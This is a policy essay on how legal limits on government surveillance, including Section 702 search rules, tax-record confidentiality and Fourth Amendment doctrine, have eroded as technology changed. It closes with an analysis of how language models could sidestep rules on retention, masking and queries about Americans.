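In 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court began ordering large telephone companies to give the NSA their call records in bulk. The records were metadata, and nearly all concerned people whom nobody suspected of anything. The court accepted this because the NSA promised to limit how it searched them. An analyst had to start from a number that the agency had a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" was linked to one of several named terrorist groups. The analyst could then look at the numbers in contact with it, those numbers' contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. Kerr recommended much the same design five years later, when the program was still secret.

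In January 2009 the Justice Department told the court that the NSA had not been following the rule. The agency's software compared each day's incoming records with an alert list of telephone numbers. Only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list that month had met the suspicion standard. The NSA said its staff had understood the rule to cover searches of archived records, but not comparisons of new records as they arrived.

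Judge Reggie Walton rejected that explanation in an order of 2 March 2009, which the government declassified in 2013. He wrote that the NSA had broken the suspicion rule so often and so systematically that this part of the program had "never functioned effectively". The court had not known, because the government's reports had described the alert list inaccurately for more than two years. The NSA told the court that no single person at the agency had a complete technical understanding of the system.

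This last admission suggests that much of the problem was confusion. An agency can obey a limit on searching only if its staff know what their tools do with the data, and the NSA's lawyers and engineers evidently did not know this about the alert list. But the confusion happened to favour the agency, and it lasted until someone from the Justice Department asked how the list worked.

Walton then required the NSA to get the court's approval for each number, except where there was an immediate threat to life. That September, after the NSA had reviewed its systems, he let it approve numbers itself again. The NSA also installed software that blocked searches starting from unapproved numbers. In 2012 analysts used fewer than 300 approved numbers, according to a later review by a federal privacy board. So the suspicion rule seems to have worked much better in the program's last years, when it no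 longer depended only on analysts remembering it. Congress ended the government's bulk holdings in 2015.

### How Americans' messages get into Section 702 data

Under Section 702, the NSA or the FBI selects a telephone number or email address and writes down why it believes the user is a foreigner abroad who is likely to have foreign intelligence. The provider must then hand over the user's communications. The law forbids targeting an American anywhere, or targeting a foreigner to reach a particular person in the United States. But the government still collects Americans' messages to and from the targets, which officials call incidental collection. This is lawful and, with hundreds of thousands of targets, common.

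The FBI receives data only on targets relevant to its own open national security investigations. ODNI says these were about 3% of all targets in 2025, or more than 10,000 people. An FBI employee may search the unprocessed messages only to find foreign intelligence, and must have specific facts suggesting that the search will find some. The employee must also tailor the search so that it doesn't return a lot of other material. No judge has to approve the search, even when the search term is an American's name.

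Critics call searches for an American's messages in data the government already holds "backdoor searches", since the government could not have targeted the American without a court order. The government replies that it holds the messages lawfully and that a search collects nothing new. That argument depends heavily on agents obeying the search rules.

### The violations and the fall in searches

For years, agencies did not reliably obey these limits. In October 2018, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2018) found that the FBI was not keeping the legally required records of its searches about Americans. It also held that the FBI's procedures, as agents carried them out, violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment.

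The problem continued between 2020 and early 2022, when FBI staff ran more than 278,000 improper searches, according to the encyclopedia article *FBI Section 702 query violations*. The article quotes the court's description of the violations as "persistent and widespread". The searches covered Black Lives Matter protesters, people involved in the attack on the Capitol of 6 January 2021, journalists and crime victims. In one case the FBI searched for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, according to *FISA Section 702* (2026) by the Brennan Center, a legal institute that campaigns for a warrant requirement.

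After that the number of FBI searches about Americans fell steeply.

| Year | FBI search terms about Americans | FBI batch jobs | Search terms about Americans at the NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 | 153 (March to November only) | – |
| 2023 | 57,094 | 62 | 3,755 |
| 2024 | 5,518 | 13 | 7,845 |
| 2025 | 7,413 | – | 7,724 |

FBI years run from December to November. A batch job is a single operation that runs many searches with one shared justification.

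The FBI made the first changes itself. From 2021 it altered its software, which had included Section 702 data in searches by default, so that employees had to choose to include it. It also began requiring a lawyer's approval for large batch jobs, and later for all of them, and made employees write down their reasons for searching for an American. Congress put these rules into law in April 2024 in the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act, which renewed Section 702. The Act also required audits of every FBI search about an American and banned searches made only to find evidence of a crime, with exceptions for threats to life and for the duty to give evidence to defendants.

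The number of search terms had more than halved by November 2023, before Congress acted, so the internal changes probably caused much of the early decline. The number then fell by 90% in the year the new law took effect. ODNI attributes this to technical controls, policy and employees' caution as they tried to apply the new rules correctly. The number of batch jobs, each of which could contain a very large number of names, also fell. The government reported those to the court separately, which supports the evidence of a decline.

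For 2021 the government originally reported up to 3.4 million FBI searches, including repeated uses of the same term. From 2022 it counted each term only once, so the 3.4 million is not directly comparable with the 119,383. Without repeats, the 2021 figure is just under 3 million, of which about 1.9 million came from one investigation into cyberattacks. The figures since 2022 all use this method, but they count terms rather than searches or people. One American may account for ten terms, and a term that an agent uses fifty times counts once. If a batch of 50 terms includes one American, the FBI counts all 50.

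The FBI's searches for Americans in Section 702 data rose from 5,518 to 7,413, an increase of a third that ODNI describes as slight. The FBI reported the higher figure to Congress in a March 2026 letter without explaining the rise, according to The Record. The FBI's figure alone is a poor measure of how often the government looks for Americans in this data, because the other agencies' total more than doubled in 2024, when the FBI's was falling fastest. The increase at the other agencies does not mean that searches moved there from the FBI, because each agency can search only its own data, and the NSA counts terms it has approved, whether or not an analyst uses them.

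The searches also seem to have improved in quality. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) reviewed audits of 17 FBI field divisions and found that 171 of 19,364 searches (0.9%) had failed to meet the standard. Earlier opinions had reported failure rates of 1.8% in April 2023, 4.2% in April 2024 and 1.1% in September 2024. The results varied by division, with 46 of 396 searches failing in one. Of the first 4,732 searches about Americans that the Justice Department checked under the 2024 law, 31 were improper. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) found in 2026 that the FBI's auditing had also become more thorough.

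The audit covers every search, but the auditors work from the FBI's own records, and the 2025 opinion describes errors in them. In one quarter, the government found 56 searches about Americans labeled as searches about foreigners, and 261 searches about foreigners labeled as searches about Americans. Of those 261, 113 were mislabeled deliberately during system tests.

### Searches that nobody counted

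The larger gap was a feature in an FBI system whose name the court has kept secret. An employee could pick a case number or a target's account from a menu, see a list of everyone who had been in contact with the target, and select one of those people to read the messages. Selecting an American's email address from the list required no written reason or prior approval, although the rules required both if the employee typed the same address into a search box.

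Justice Department officials learned of the feature in August 2024, according to the Brennan Center. They took until February 2025 to conclude that selecting a name was a query, and then had the FBI switch the feature off. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court noted that the Department had no access to historical data that would show whether those searches had been proper. The court approved another year of Section 702 surveillance in the same opinion. The FBI has promised to tell the court before restoring the feature and to explain how it will comply.

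A court opinion establishes that the FBI's count of its searches left out those made with at least one tool. The true number for 2024 must be higher than 5,518 if employees used that tool to look up any Americans not already in the total, but nobody knows by how much. Goitein (2026), who directs the Brennan Center's work on national security, pointed out in testimony to Congress that the low violation rate leaves out the same searches. The Justice Department's Inspector General had also found fewer violations, but warned that it was much too soon to conclude that they had ended.

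There may be more such tools. In March 2026 the court issued another opinion, which was still secret in early December. According to newspaper reports summarized by the Brennan Center, the FBI had been using a second, similar filter, apparently with the Justice Department's approval, and the NSA and the CIA had comparable ones. The court reportedly ordered the agencies to re-engineer the filters to comply with the rules on searching for Americans. The American Prospect (2026) attributes this to unclassified talking points that the Trump administration sent to Congress and the *New York Times* obtained. If the reports are right, the 2025 figures are incomplete too. This evidence is weaker than the 2025 opinion because it comes second-hand from a document the public cannot read, but the administration is unlikely to have invented a violation in its own talking points.

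In its 2025 opinion, the court mentions two more borderline tools. One, a set of automatic alerts that marked items in an FBI database, may have caused the FBI to keep some of those items past the usual five-year limit. The FBI could not work out how many because it could not tell which marks the alerts had made. The other, an NSA system, let analysts search Section 702 data using identifiers from a different surveillance program without confirming that the searches met the Section 702 standard. The court had already found the government's answers about that system insufficient.

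All of these cases resemble the alert list of 2009. People pictured the act covered by the rule as someone typing a name into a box, and engineers then built something that produced the same result in another way. Nothing in the 2025 opinion suggests that anyone designed the filter to evade the law. It looks like a convenience feature that someone added without asking a lawyer. This makes the problem harder to prevent, because every software update can create a new way to search, and a language model that answers questions about a database creates even more.

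### Would a warrant rule work better?

The main proposal for reform is to make agents get a judge's approval before they search the data for an American. In April 2024 an amendment to require this failed in the House of Representatives on a tied vote, 212 to 212. In February 2025 a federal trial court held in *United States v. Hasbajrami* that the Fourth Amendment requires a warrant for each search that uses an American's name or identifier, unless a recognized exception applies. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* describes it as the first court to reach this conclusion, and reports that the case went to a federal appeals court. The trial judge still refused to exclude the evidence against the defendant, because the agents had acted in good faith.

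Supporters of a warrant rule can cite the 3,934 search terms the FBI reported in 2025 where the American was a target or subject of one of its investigations, more than half of the total. Investigators ordinarily need a warrant to read such people's private messages. Opponents can cite another 786 terms, which the FBI searched mainly to protect the person concerned, such as the possible victim of a foreign hacking operation. An agent would often struggle to show probable cause about a victim. Most reform bills therefore need exceptions for consent and emergencies, and those exceptions would need policing too.

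Reopening the question also faces political resistance. One objection, made in an essay from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania, is that the 2026 reform bills largely repackage proposals Congress rejected two years earlier.

A warrant rule would bring in an outside judge, which made a large difference to police wiretapping. But if the rule also applied only to a "query", it would not solve the problem of the filters, because an agent who did not think he was making a query would not ask for a warrant. The Brennan Center instead proposes that agents need an order before *accessing* an American's communications, however they found them. That requirement is closer to the harm and would be harder to bypass with new software.

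### The lapse of June 2026

Congress gave Section 702 an expiry date in 2008 and has set a new one at each renewal. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* notes that Congress has generally made its changes to the law at these renewals. The FBI's search rules became law this way. But the 2024 renewal also widened the program by enlarging the range of companies that must help and adding international drug trafficking to the definition of foreign intelligence.

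The drug provision shows how the uses of the data can spread. The government soon asked the surveillance court for permission to target foreigners who were likely to have information about the drug trade, even if they had no connection with a foreign government or terrorist group. The court refused in February 2025 because it thought the messages would include evidence of ordinary drug crime and a lot about Americans that was not foreign intelligence, and it found the rules on searching and sharing too loose. In April it approved a revised version, under which only the NSA and the CIA may hold the unprocessed data, though they can pass evidence of drug offences to the FBI. The court tightened the conditions, but the wider purpose went ahead because Congress had voted for it.

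The law was next due to expire on 20 April 2026, but Congress extended it to 12 June. On 11 June the House voted down a further extension, and the law lapsed for the first time since 2008. EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026) had predicted the lapse. Privacy was only part of the reason. President Trump had chosen Bill Pulte, a housing finance official, as acting Director of National Intelligence, and Democrats refused to support any extension while Pulte was in line for the job. ASA's *FISA Section 702 Lapses as Congress and White House Clash Over Extension* (2026) reports that Trump also tied his own support to an election bill.

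Collection continued under the court approval of March 2026, which the 2008 law keeps in force until 17 March 2027. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the limits continue along with the powers. The surveillance court still oversees the program, and companies must still obey the orders they have received and are still protected from lawsuits. A company could challenge an order, but in 2008 the court enforced such an order under similar wording after an earlier surveillance law had expired.

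Once the approval runs out, the government will generally have to go back to the 1978 procedure, which requires a separate court order for each target. A week before the lapse, the Republican chairs of the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees urged Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have the intelligence agencies identify what they might lose and, if necessary, draft an executive order authorizing surveillance to fill the gap. President Bush also authorized surveillance outside the statute in 2001, but in secret.

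In early December 2026 Congress had still not renewed the law. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, wanted to attach a renewal to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, also wanted to renew it before the new Congress arrived with Democratic majorities. Otherwise, he said, "it's going to be a very different 702" (Baratta, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, 2026). Senator Ron Wyden, who has sought a warrant rule for years, told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform (*Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026). On 7 December dozens of House members from both parties asked their leaders to keep the renewal out of must-pass bills and vote on it separately (Common Dreams, *Lawmakers Warn Against Warrantless Spying Powers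 Attached to Any Must-Pass Bills*, 2026).

An expiry date on a permission seems to help the people who want limits. If Congress does nothing, the permission ends, so its supporters have to come back and bargain. Himes hurried because he expected a worse deal if he waited, which is good evidence that this pressure is real. If Section 702 had been permanent, Wyden would have had to find the votes for a new restriction against an agency content with the status quo. An expiry date on a restriction would instead help its opponents, who would only need to wait.

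An expiry date creates less pressure than it appears to, though. In both 2024 and 2026, the government obtained a fresh yearly approval shortly before the deadline, so surveillance could continue for most of a year if the law lapsed. Bargaining over renewal can also widen a program, as it did with the drug provision. And an expiry date does little to make agencies obey the limits between renewals. It gives Congress a reason to review the record, but in 2024 Congress voted about four months before the Justice Department's overseers learned of the FBI's filter.

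### Tax returns and immigration enforcement

Kerr cites the confidentiality of tax returns as an existing use restriction. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) knows where people live and what they earn, but it does not normally share this with the FBI for criminal investigations. Kerr says such rules treat the government as a "they" rather than an "it". For the FBI, a rule that keeps the data inside the IRS works much like a limit on collection.

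Congress wrote the modern rule on tax privacy in 1976, after the Nixon White House tried to use tax records against its opponents. Section 6103 of the tax code makes returns confidential, with listed exceptions. One lets the IRS give certain information, including an address, to officials investigating a crime unrelated to tax. The request must give the taxpayer's name and address and explain what the investigation is about. For decades the IRS encouraged immigrants without legal status to file returns, and many did so on the understanding that it would not pass their details to immigration officers.

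In April 2025 the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security signed an agreement to share addresses under that exception, and the acting head of the IRS resigned. Immigrant groups sued. In May a federal judge in Washington, Dabney Friedrich, refused to block the agreement because, as written, it allowed only the kind of request that the statute permits. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) then asked for the addresses of about 1.28 million people. In August the IRS supplied roughly 47,000.

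Another judge in Washington, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, looked at how the agencies had carried out the sharing and halted it in November 2025. The statute requires the requesting agency to supply the taxpayer's address, which keeps the agency from using the IRS to find people. The IRS had not properly checked whether ICE had done this. In February 2026 Kollar-Kotelly put the number of unlawful disclosures at about 42,695. In the same week a federal appeals court upheld Friedrich's refusal to block the agreement itself. The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the appeals case was mainly about the text of the agreement and Kollar-Kotelly's was about what the IRS did under it.

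The tax rule lasted much longer than most of the limits in this history, and the Nixon scandal was probably one reason. The IRS also had its own motive to protect the data, because people are more willing to file when they trust the agency. But the rule depended on the IRS being able to refuse other departments. When the president's appointees at both departments agreed to share the data, the officials who would normally have refused were working under them. Congress had not changed the statute, and the courts did enforce it, but only after ICE had the addresses. In February 2026, a judge in Massachusetts ordered ICE not to use or act on them, which left taxpayers relying on a second use restriction, this time on the agency that had sought the data.

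## What happens to a use restriction when the technology changes?

When the technology changes, a use restriction usually stays in force but covers less of the conduct it was meant to limit. This happened on a small scale inside single agencies, with the NSA's alert list and the FBI's filter, and it has also happened to whole statutes and to the Fourth Amendment. Courts and Congress have closed many of the gaps, but doing so has typically taken seven to fifteen years, and some gaps are still open.

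### How a rule misses its target

Lawmakers can rarely forbid a harm directly. A ban on "learning too much about someone's private life," for example, would be too vague for a police officer to follow or a court to enforce. So they choose an act that anyone doing the harm would have to perform, and make that act the rule's trigger. In 1968, anyone who wanted to know what two people were saying on the telephone had to listen to the call, so a rule about listening protected the conversation.

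New technology can provide the same information without the act that triggers the restriction. If a rule restricts listening to conversations, it does not cover reading the messages two people send each other by computer. New technology can also make a legal act so easy that it does a new kind of damage. Police have always been free to follow a suspect down the street, but a department could spare officers for only a few suspects. With everyone's location records, it can trace people's movements across a whole city, including those from last month.

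Nobody breaks the rule in either case, so an audit that checks whether agents obeyed it will not reveal the problem.

### Dialed numbers and email

The Wiretap Act of 1968 defined interception as the "aural acquisition" of a communication's contents, meaning acquisition by ear. In 1977 the Supreme Court held in *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* that this did not cover a pen register, which records the numbers a telephone dials. A pen register picks up no sound and does not show whether anyone answered.

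Two years later, *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) placed dialed numbers outside the Fourth Amendment's protection too. A man had robbed a woman in Baltimore and then kept telephoning her. The police had the telephone company put a pen register on a suspect's line without a warrant, and it recorded a call to her number. The Court held by five votes to three that the suspect had no legitimate expectation of privacy in the numbers he dialed, because he had given them to the telephone company. Lawyers call this reasoning the third-party doctrine. The case concerned one man's telephone, but in 2013 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court relied on it to uphold the NSA's bulk collection of call records.

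Email was outside the 1968 Act as well, since nobody acquires it by ear. Engineers were sending messages between computers by 1971, and companies were selling email services by the early 1980s. Congress updated the law with the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, which extended the definition of interception to "aural or other acquisition" and added electronic communications to the calls and conversations already protected. It also required a court order for a pen register, though a judge must grant one if a prosecutor certifies that the numbers are relevant to an investigation. Email still got less protection than telephone calls. The Wiretap Act's own rule that courts must exclude illegally intercepted calls does not apply to email.

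The 1986 Act also contained a new rule that stopped making sense as email changed. The government needed a warrant to get an email that a company had stored for 180 days or less, but only a subpoena or a weaker court order for older messages. Storage was expensive in 1986 and people normally downloaded their mail, so a message left on a company's computer for six months looked abandoned. After free webmail arrived, people began to keep years of mail online. In 2010 a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* that the Fourth Amendment requires a warrant for stored email, and the large providers have generally insisted on one since. Congress has never corrected the statute. The House voted 419 to 0 to do so in 2016, but the Senate did not take up the bill.

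### Heat, cell towers and geofences

In 1992 federal agents parked near Danny Kyllo's house in Oregon and pointed a thermal imager at it, looking for the heat of lamps used to grow marijuana. The Supreme Court held in *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), by five votes to four, that this was a search. Under the Court's test, police conduct a search when they use a device to learn details of a home that they could once have learned only by going in, at least where the device is not in "general public use".

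That last condition makes the protection weaker as the device spreads. Justice John Paul Stevens called this perverse in dissent, because the threat to privacy grows as intrusive equipment becomes easier to get. Thermal cameras that plug into a phone now cost a few hundred dollars. The Supreme Court has not revisited the condition, but a lower court could reasonably find that thermal imagers are now in general public use. A similar condition in a rule about AI would be close to useless, since language models were in general public use within months of ChatGPT's release.

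*Kyllo* also raises the problem that the government can infer private facts from what it collects in public. An essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, observes that the imager collected only heat that had already left the house, yet the justices on both sides seemed to agree that using a scanner good enough to show people moving around inside would be a search. The essay also gives examples from computer networks. Some encrypted connections send each keystroke separately, so the timing can reveal the words, and the size of a downloaded file can identify a film. A rule that protects contents more strictly than metadata will weaken as analysis improves, even if the government collects the same data as before.

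*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) involved a large body of metadata. Police investigating a string of robberies had obtained, without a warrant, records of which cell towers a suspect's phone had connected to over seven days. The government relied on *Smith* because the phone company held the records. The Court ruled against the government by five votes to four. Following someone for a long time used to be "difficult and costly and therefore rarely undertaken", in the words of an earlier opinion, so people could reasonably expect that nobody was doing it. In effect, the Court replaced a practical limit that had disappeared with a legal one. But it left *Smith* in place for dialed numbers and described its ruling as narrow.

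The next case was about a search that begins with a place instead of a suspect. In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. The police got a geofence warrant, which ordered Google to produce data on every phone within 150 metres of the credit union around the time of the robbery. Google's Location History service logged a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 metres. Google first gave the police anonymous data on 19 users. The police picked nine of them, received two hours of movements for each, and then asked for the names of three. One was Okello Chatrie, whom prosecutors charged with the robbery.

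In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), decided on 29 June, the Supreme Court held that obtaining this location data was a search. The Court rejected the government's argument that two hours of data was too little to count, saying that the Fourth Amendment does not depend on how much information the government takes. It also rejected the argument that users had chosen to share their locations, because Google repeatedly prompted them to turn the service on and warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" without it. According to CyberScoop (2026), dissenting justices predicted "seismic" effects on Fourth Amendment law.

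The ruling may not help Chatrie. The Court left the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was valid and, if not, whether prosecutors can still use the evidence because the police relied on the warrant in good faith. The ruling also came eleven months after the largest source of geofence data had closed. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016. It received 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In July 2025 it moved Location History from its own servers to users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer such warrants. The ruling still matters for other companies that hold location records, but Google's engineering decision ended the practice there before any nationwide rule governed it.

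### Buying what a warrant would otherwise cover

*Carpenter* and *Chatrie* both involved data that the government had demanded from a company, but agencies can also buy data. Many phone apps pass their users' location records to data brokers, who sell them. Federal agencies maintain that the warrant rule covers only compelled disclosure, and the Foundation for American Innovation notes that no court has decided whether they are right. Their argument has some appeal because brokers sell willingly and private buyers can get the same records. But the reasoning in *Carpenter* was about how much location records reveal and how little choice people have about producing them, and neither depends on whether the government paid.

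Officials admit to the practice but say little about its scale. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, confirmed in March 2026 that the bureau buys Americans' data and would not rule out buying location data. The Defense Department also acknowledges buying such data. Press reports collected in Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* (2026) suggest that the purchases are large. In 2020 the news site Motherboard reported that U.S. Special Operations Command had bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. Several branches of the military have reportedly paid for a database of internet traffic that grows by over 100 billion records a day and includes some people's browsing history.

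According to the Brennan Center (2026), a working group commissioned by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence warned that nobody in the intelligence agencies knows precisely what the agencies have bought or how they use it. The watchdog group POGO reports that the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found systemic failures to follow the department's own policies on buying technology.

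Kerr would leave these purchases outside the Fourth Amendment for now, partly because few court cases involve them. *Fourth Amendment Anti-Theory*, a review of his 2025 book *The Digital Fourth Amendment*, responds that cases are few because agencies work hard to keep the purchases out of court documents, and some vendors' contracts forbid mentioning them in legal proceedings. The review's argument is stronger, because courts can adjust a rule only when someone brings them a case, and a defendant cannot challenge an undisclosed purchase.

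In 2024 the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped agencies from buying certain data they would otherwise need a warrant for, but the Senate did not take it up. The proposal is now part of the *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026*, which members of both parties introduced in both chambers in March. A summary from Senator Lee's office (2026) lists exceptions to its ban on purchases by federal law enforcement. One covers Americans' data that an agency cannot reasonably separate from a larger dataset, provided the agency follows procedures for removing as much as it can. Brokers sell mostly in bulk, so the ban's effect would depend heavily on how strictly the Attorney General wrote those procedures. The bill was still pending in July. It would also renew Section 702 until 2030, and that law was still lapsed in early December, so Congress had evidently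 not passed the bill by then.

### Language models and stored messages

Buying data lets an agency avoid limits on collection, whereas language models affect the limits that apply once it has the data. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* (July 2026) argues that the models weaken three of the main protections for Americans whose messages end up in intelligence databases. Congress has not addressed the use of AI on this data, and anything the surveillance court has said about it is classified. The article therefore analyzes what models make possible and does not document any abuse.

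Retention limits are the simplest of these protections. Agencies must generally delete information about Americans after five years, unless a senior official determines in writing that it serves an authorized foreign intelligence purpose. The exception stayed manageable partly because people had to read the messages and write the justifications, and a model can do both for an enormous number of messages. An official who receives twenty thousand justifications a day instead of twenty can only sign them without considering each one. Even if no model writes the justifications, analysts may mark more material as potentially valuable in case a model later finds a connection that a person would miss. The five-year limit would remain in force but apply to less and less of the data.

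Agencies also mask Americans' names in the reports they circulate, replacing them with labels like "USP1". A reader who wants the name has to ask the agency that wrote the report, which decides whether the reader needs it and records the decision. Masking works as long as the rest of the report doesn't reveal who the person is. But language models are good at identifying people from what they say and how they say it. In studies that *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* cites, models matched pseudonymous online accounts to LinkedIn profiles and identified some participants in a set of interviews after researchers had removed identifying details. An analyst could ask a model to compare several masked reports and get a probable name without asking the agency, so there would be no decision to record.

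The studies show that this works for some people, but an intelligence report may contain fewer clues than an interview. The formal procedure gives the reader either the right name or no name, while a model may confidently supply the wrong one, which could lead investigators to someone the report was never about.

Section 702's special requirements for searches about Americans are triggered when someone enters an American's identifier, such as a name or an email address. A model can search by meaning, without an identifier. In Just Security's example, an analyst asks a model who is organizing a protest. The model can pick out a person whose messages never contain the word "protest", even though nobody has entered that person's name. It can also write and refine its own search terms. The analyst gets information about a particular American because the model had access to everyone's messages.

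The FBI's general rule that a search must be likely to find foreign intelligence would still apply, so a question about a purely domestic protest would fail. But an analyst who suspected that foreign money was behind the protest could probably meet that standard. Because the question contained no American's identifier, the extra steps for searches about Americans would not apply, and the FBI's published count of search terms about Americans would not include it. The Justice Department might decide that such a question is a query about an American, as it did with selections from the FBI's filter, but it would first have to learn how people were using the model.

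AI models may also increase the number of Americans whose messages are in the database. Just Security points out that AI could help the NSA choose many more foreign targets, and the NSA also collects the messages those targets exchange with Americans. The government has refused to estimate how many Americans' messages it collects under Section 702, so the public might not learn of an increase.

Fewer safeguards against any of this apply to data collected under Executive Order 12333, the presidential order that governs much intelligence collection abroad. The order permits bulk collection with no specific target. One NSA program recorded virtually every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept the recordings for thirty days. The executive branch alone writes and supervises the rules for this data, and the FBI has no specific rules for searching it for information about Americans. No court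 oversees the collection, so no court can extend the rules to a new technique.

### Does acquiring a model count as collecting its training data?

A commercial language model is trained on vast amounts of text, much of it about Americans. If an intelligence agency's buying access to the model counts as "collecting" that text, the rules on storing, searching and deleting Americans' information apply from the first day; otherwise, they apply later or never.

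Lawyers in the Biden administration settled on an answer in a four-page directive, which the White House released in November 2024 after inquiries from the *New York Times*. Savage, in *Spy agency memo sets rules for artificial intelligence, Americans’ private data*, describes its main distinctions:

- Acquiring a model does not generally count as collecting its training data. It might count if the agency can get at the data in its original form and has both the authority and the intention to do so.
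- If an agency uses its own data about Americans to modify a model, or connects the model to that data, the existing rules apply. For data collected under FISA, it must first consult the Justice Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.
- If a model's answer contains information about an American that the agency did not have, the agency has collected it once an analyst copies, saves or uses it.

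The administration's lawyers feared that applying the privacy rules at the moment of purchase would severely hamper experiments with AI. Their concern was fair, because nearly every capable model was trained on Americans' data and the agencies would have had trouble using any of them. But a purchase leaves a contract for auditors to check, and the directive instead applies the rules when an individual analyst decides to use an answer, which may leave no record. It asks agencies only to "consider what documentation, if any, is appropriate" for prompts meant to return information about Americans. Under the directive, an analyst who reads an answer and does nothing with it has collected nothing, and an auditor would find it hard to distinguish that analyst from one who acted on the answer without saving it.

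The lawyers expected their answers to become outdated quickly and told the government to revisit them within six months. That task fell to the Trump administration. In June 2026 President Trump rescinded the larger Biden memorandum on AI and national security that the directive accompanied, so it is unclear whether the directive is still in force.

### How long the updates took

One reply is that the law adapts. The best-known version is Kerr's theory of equilibrium-adjustment. When a new technology greatly expands the government's power, courts can tighten the rules to restore the earlier balance, and when technology helps criminals hide, courts can loosen them. *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* fit this description well. *Fourth Amendment Anti-Theory* objects that it fits every other outcome too, since a court that keeps the old rule can be said to have found no great change in power. Kerr also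 thinks *Carpenter* was wrongly decided. If he and the Supreme Court can disagree about whether tracking a phone for a week upsets the balance, the theory is little help in predicting when a court will act.

The dates are a better test.

| Gap in the law | When it opened | When it closed | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email in transit | 1971, early messages between computers | 1986, Congress | 15 |
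| Radio part of cordless telephone calls | 1986, Congress left it out | 1994, Congress | 8 |
| Thermal imaging of homes | 1992, scan of Kyllo's house | 2001, Supreme Court | 9 |
| Cell-tower records | 2011, request for Carpenter's records | 2018, Supreme Court | 7 |
| Geofence data | 2016, first warrant to Google | 2026, Supreme Court | 10 |
| Location data from brokers | 2020 at the latest | Still open | 6 or more |

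These figures probably understate the courts' delays, because police were using thermal imagers and cell-tower records before the events in *Kyllo* and *Carpenter*. The table also leaves out gaps that never closed, such as the Fourth Amendment's lack of protection for dialed numbers, now 47 years old. Counting from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, a delay of seven to fifteen years would put the first settled rules for language models between 2029 and 2037. By then, the models in use may have little in common with the ones that prompted the rules.

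A law that extends a restriction to new technology can also help those who conduct surveillance. The 1994 law that protected cordless calls mainly required telephone companies to build their networks so that the police could still tap them.

A use restriction can be repaired faster when an overseer is already in place. Justice Department lawyers, who were already reviewing the FBI's searches, had its filter switched off about six months after learning of it. The repair didn't have to wait for a criminal defendant to discover the filter and appeal to the Supreme Court. Six months is still slow for a decision about one menu in one program, and nobody outside the government knows how long the filter had been running before the lawyers learned of it.

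### Do rules about effects last longer?

The other reply is that lawmakers should write rules about effects rather than techniques. *The AI Policy Questions in the Underlying Issues of the Anthropic-Pentagon Case* (Huddleston, 2026) calls for limits on what the government may do with data that would apply equally to current and future technologies. The older cases give this idea a good deal of support. *Olmstead* tied the Fourth Amendment to physical trespass, a rule the Supreme Court eventually had to abandon. Under *Katz*, the test was whether the government had intruded on a reasonable expectation of privacy, and judges have since applied it to heat, cell towers and Google's servers. The 1986 Act contains both kinds of drafting. Its definition of an electronic communication covers almost any transfer of signs, sounds or data, so it reached text messages and video calls without amendment.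 Its 180-day rule reflected how companies stored email at the time and was out of date within about twenty years.

But *Smith* also applied the *Katz* test. The judges answered the privacy question with a shortcut, assuming that people give up their privacy in whatever they hand to a company. That assumption was tolerable for telephone numbers in 1979 but is a bad one for phones that report their location all day. When courts interpret a rule about effects, they can add a condition like this that the rule doesn't state, and later courts then have to work around the precedent.

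The Government Surveillance Reform Act shows how much new technology a carefully drafted restriction can cover. The bill defines a query as using one or more terms to retrieve information, "whether conducted through manual or automated means", including from a subset that someone has already filtered, so it would cover the FBI's menu. Except in cases such as emergencies or consent, officials would also need a warrant to read protected information from a search that uses a term associated with an American or has "a significant purpose" of finding information about one. The rule treats anyone in the United States as an American. If an analyst asked a model who was organizing a protest in Chicago, the purpose test would probably apply even though the question named nobody.

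The bill would work less well if the analyst asked which foreign governments were trying to influence American protests and the model named three organizers without being asked to. The analyst could say, perhaps truthfully, that finding Americans was not a significant purpose of the question. A model that summarized every message as it arrived might not be using "terms" to retrieve anything. The warrant requirement also does not cover metadata, from which a model may be able to infer much of the messages' content. The bill would be a large improvement on the current rule, but engineers could still unintentionally build systems that it does not cover.

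Broad wording also gives more power to whoever interprets it. *Katz* lasted because courts, rather than the police, decided what was reasonable. The intelligence agencies' 2024 framework for commercial data also focuses on effects. A dataset counts as sensitive if it contains a "substantial" volume of Americans' identifying information, or more than a trivial amount of information about their activities that reveals a "pattern of life" over an extended period. Each agency decides for itself what those words mean, and the framework does not name location data as sensitive. An agency could therefore buy two hours of location data like Chatrie's and conclude on its own that it needed no special protection.

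## Have bans on possessing surveillance tools lasted longer?

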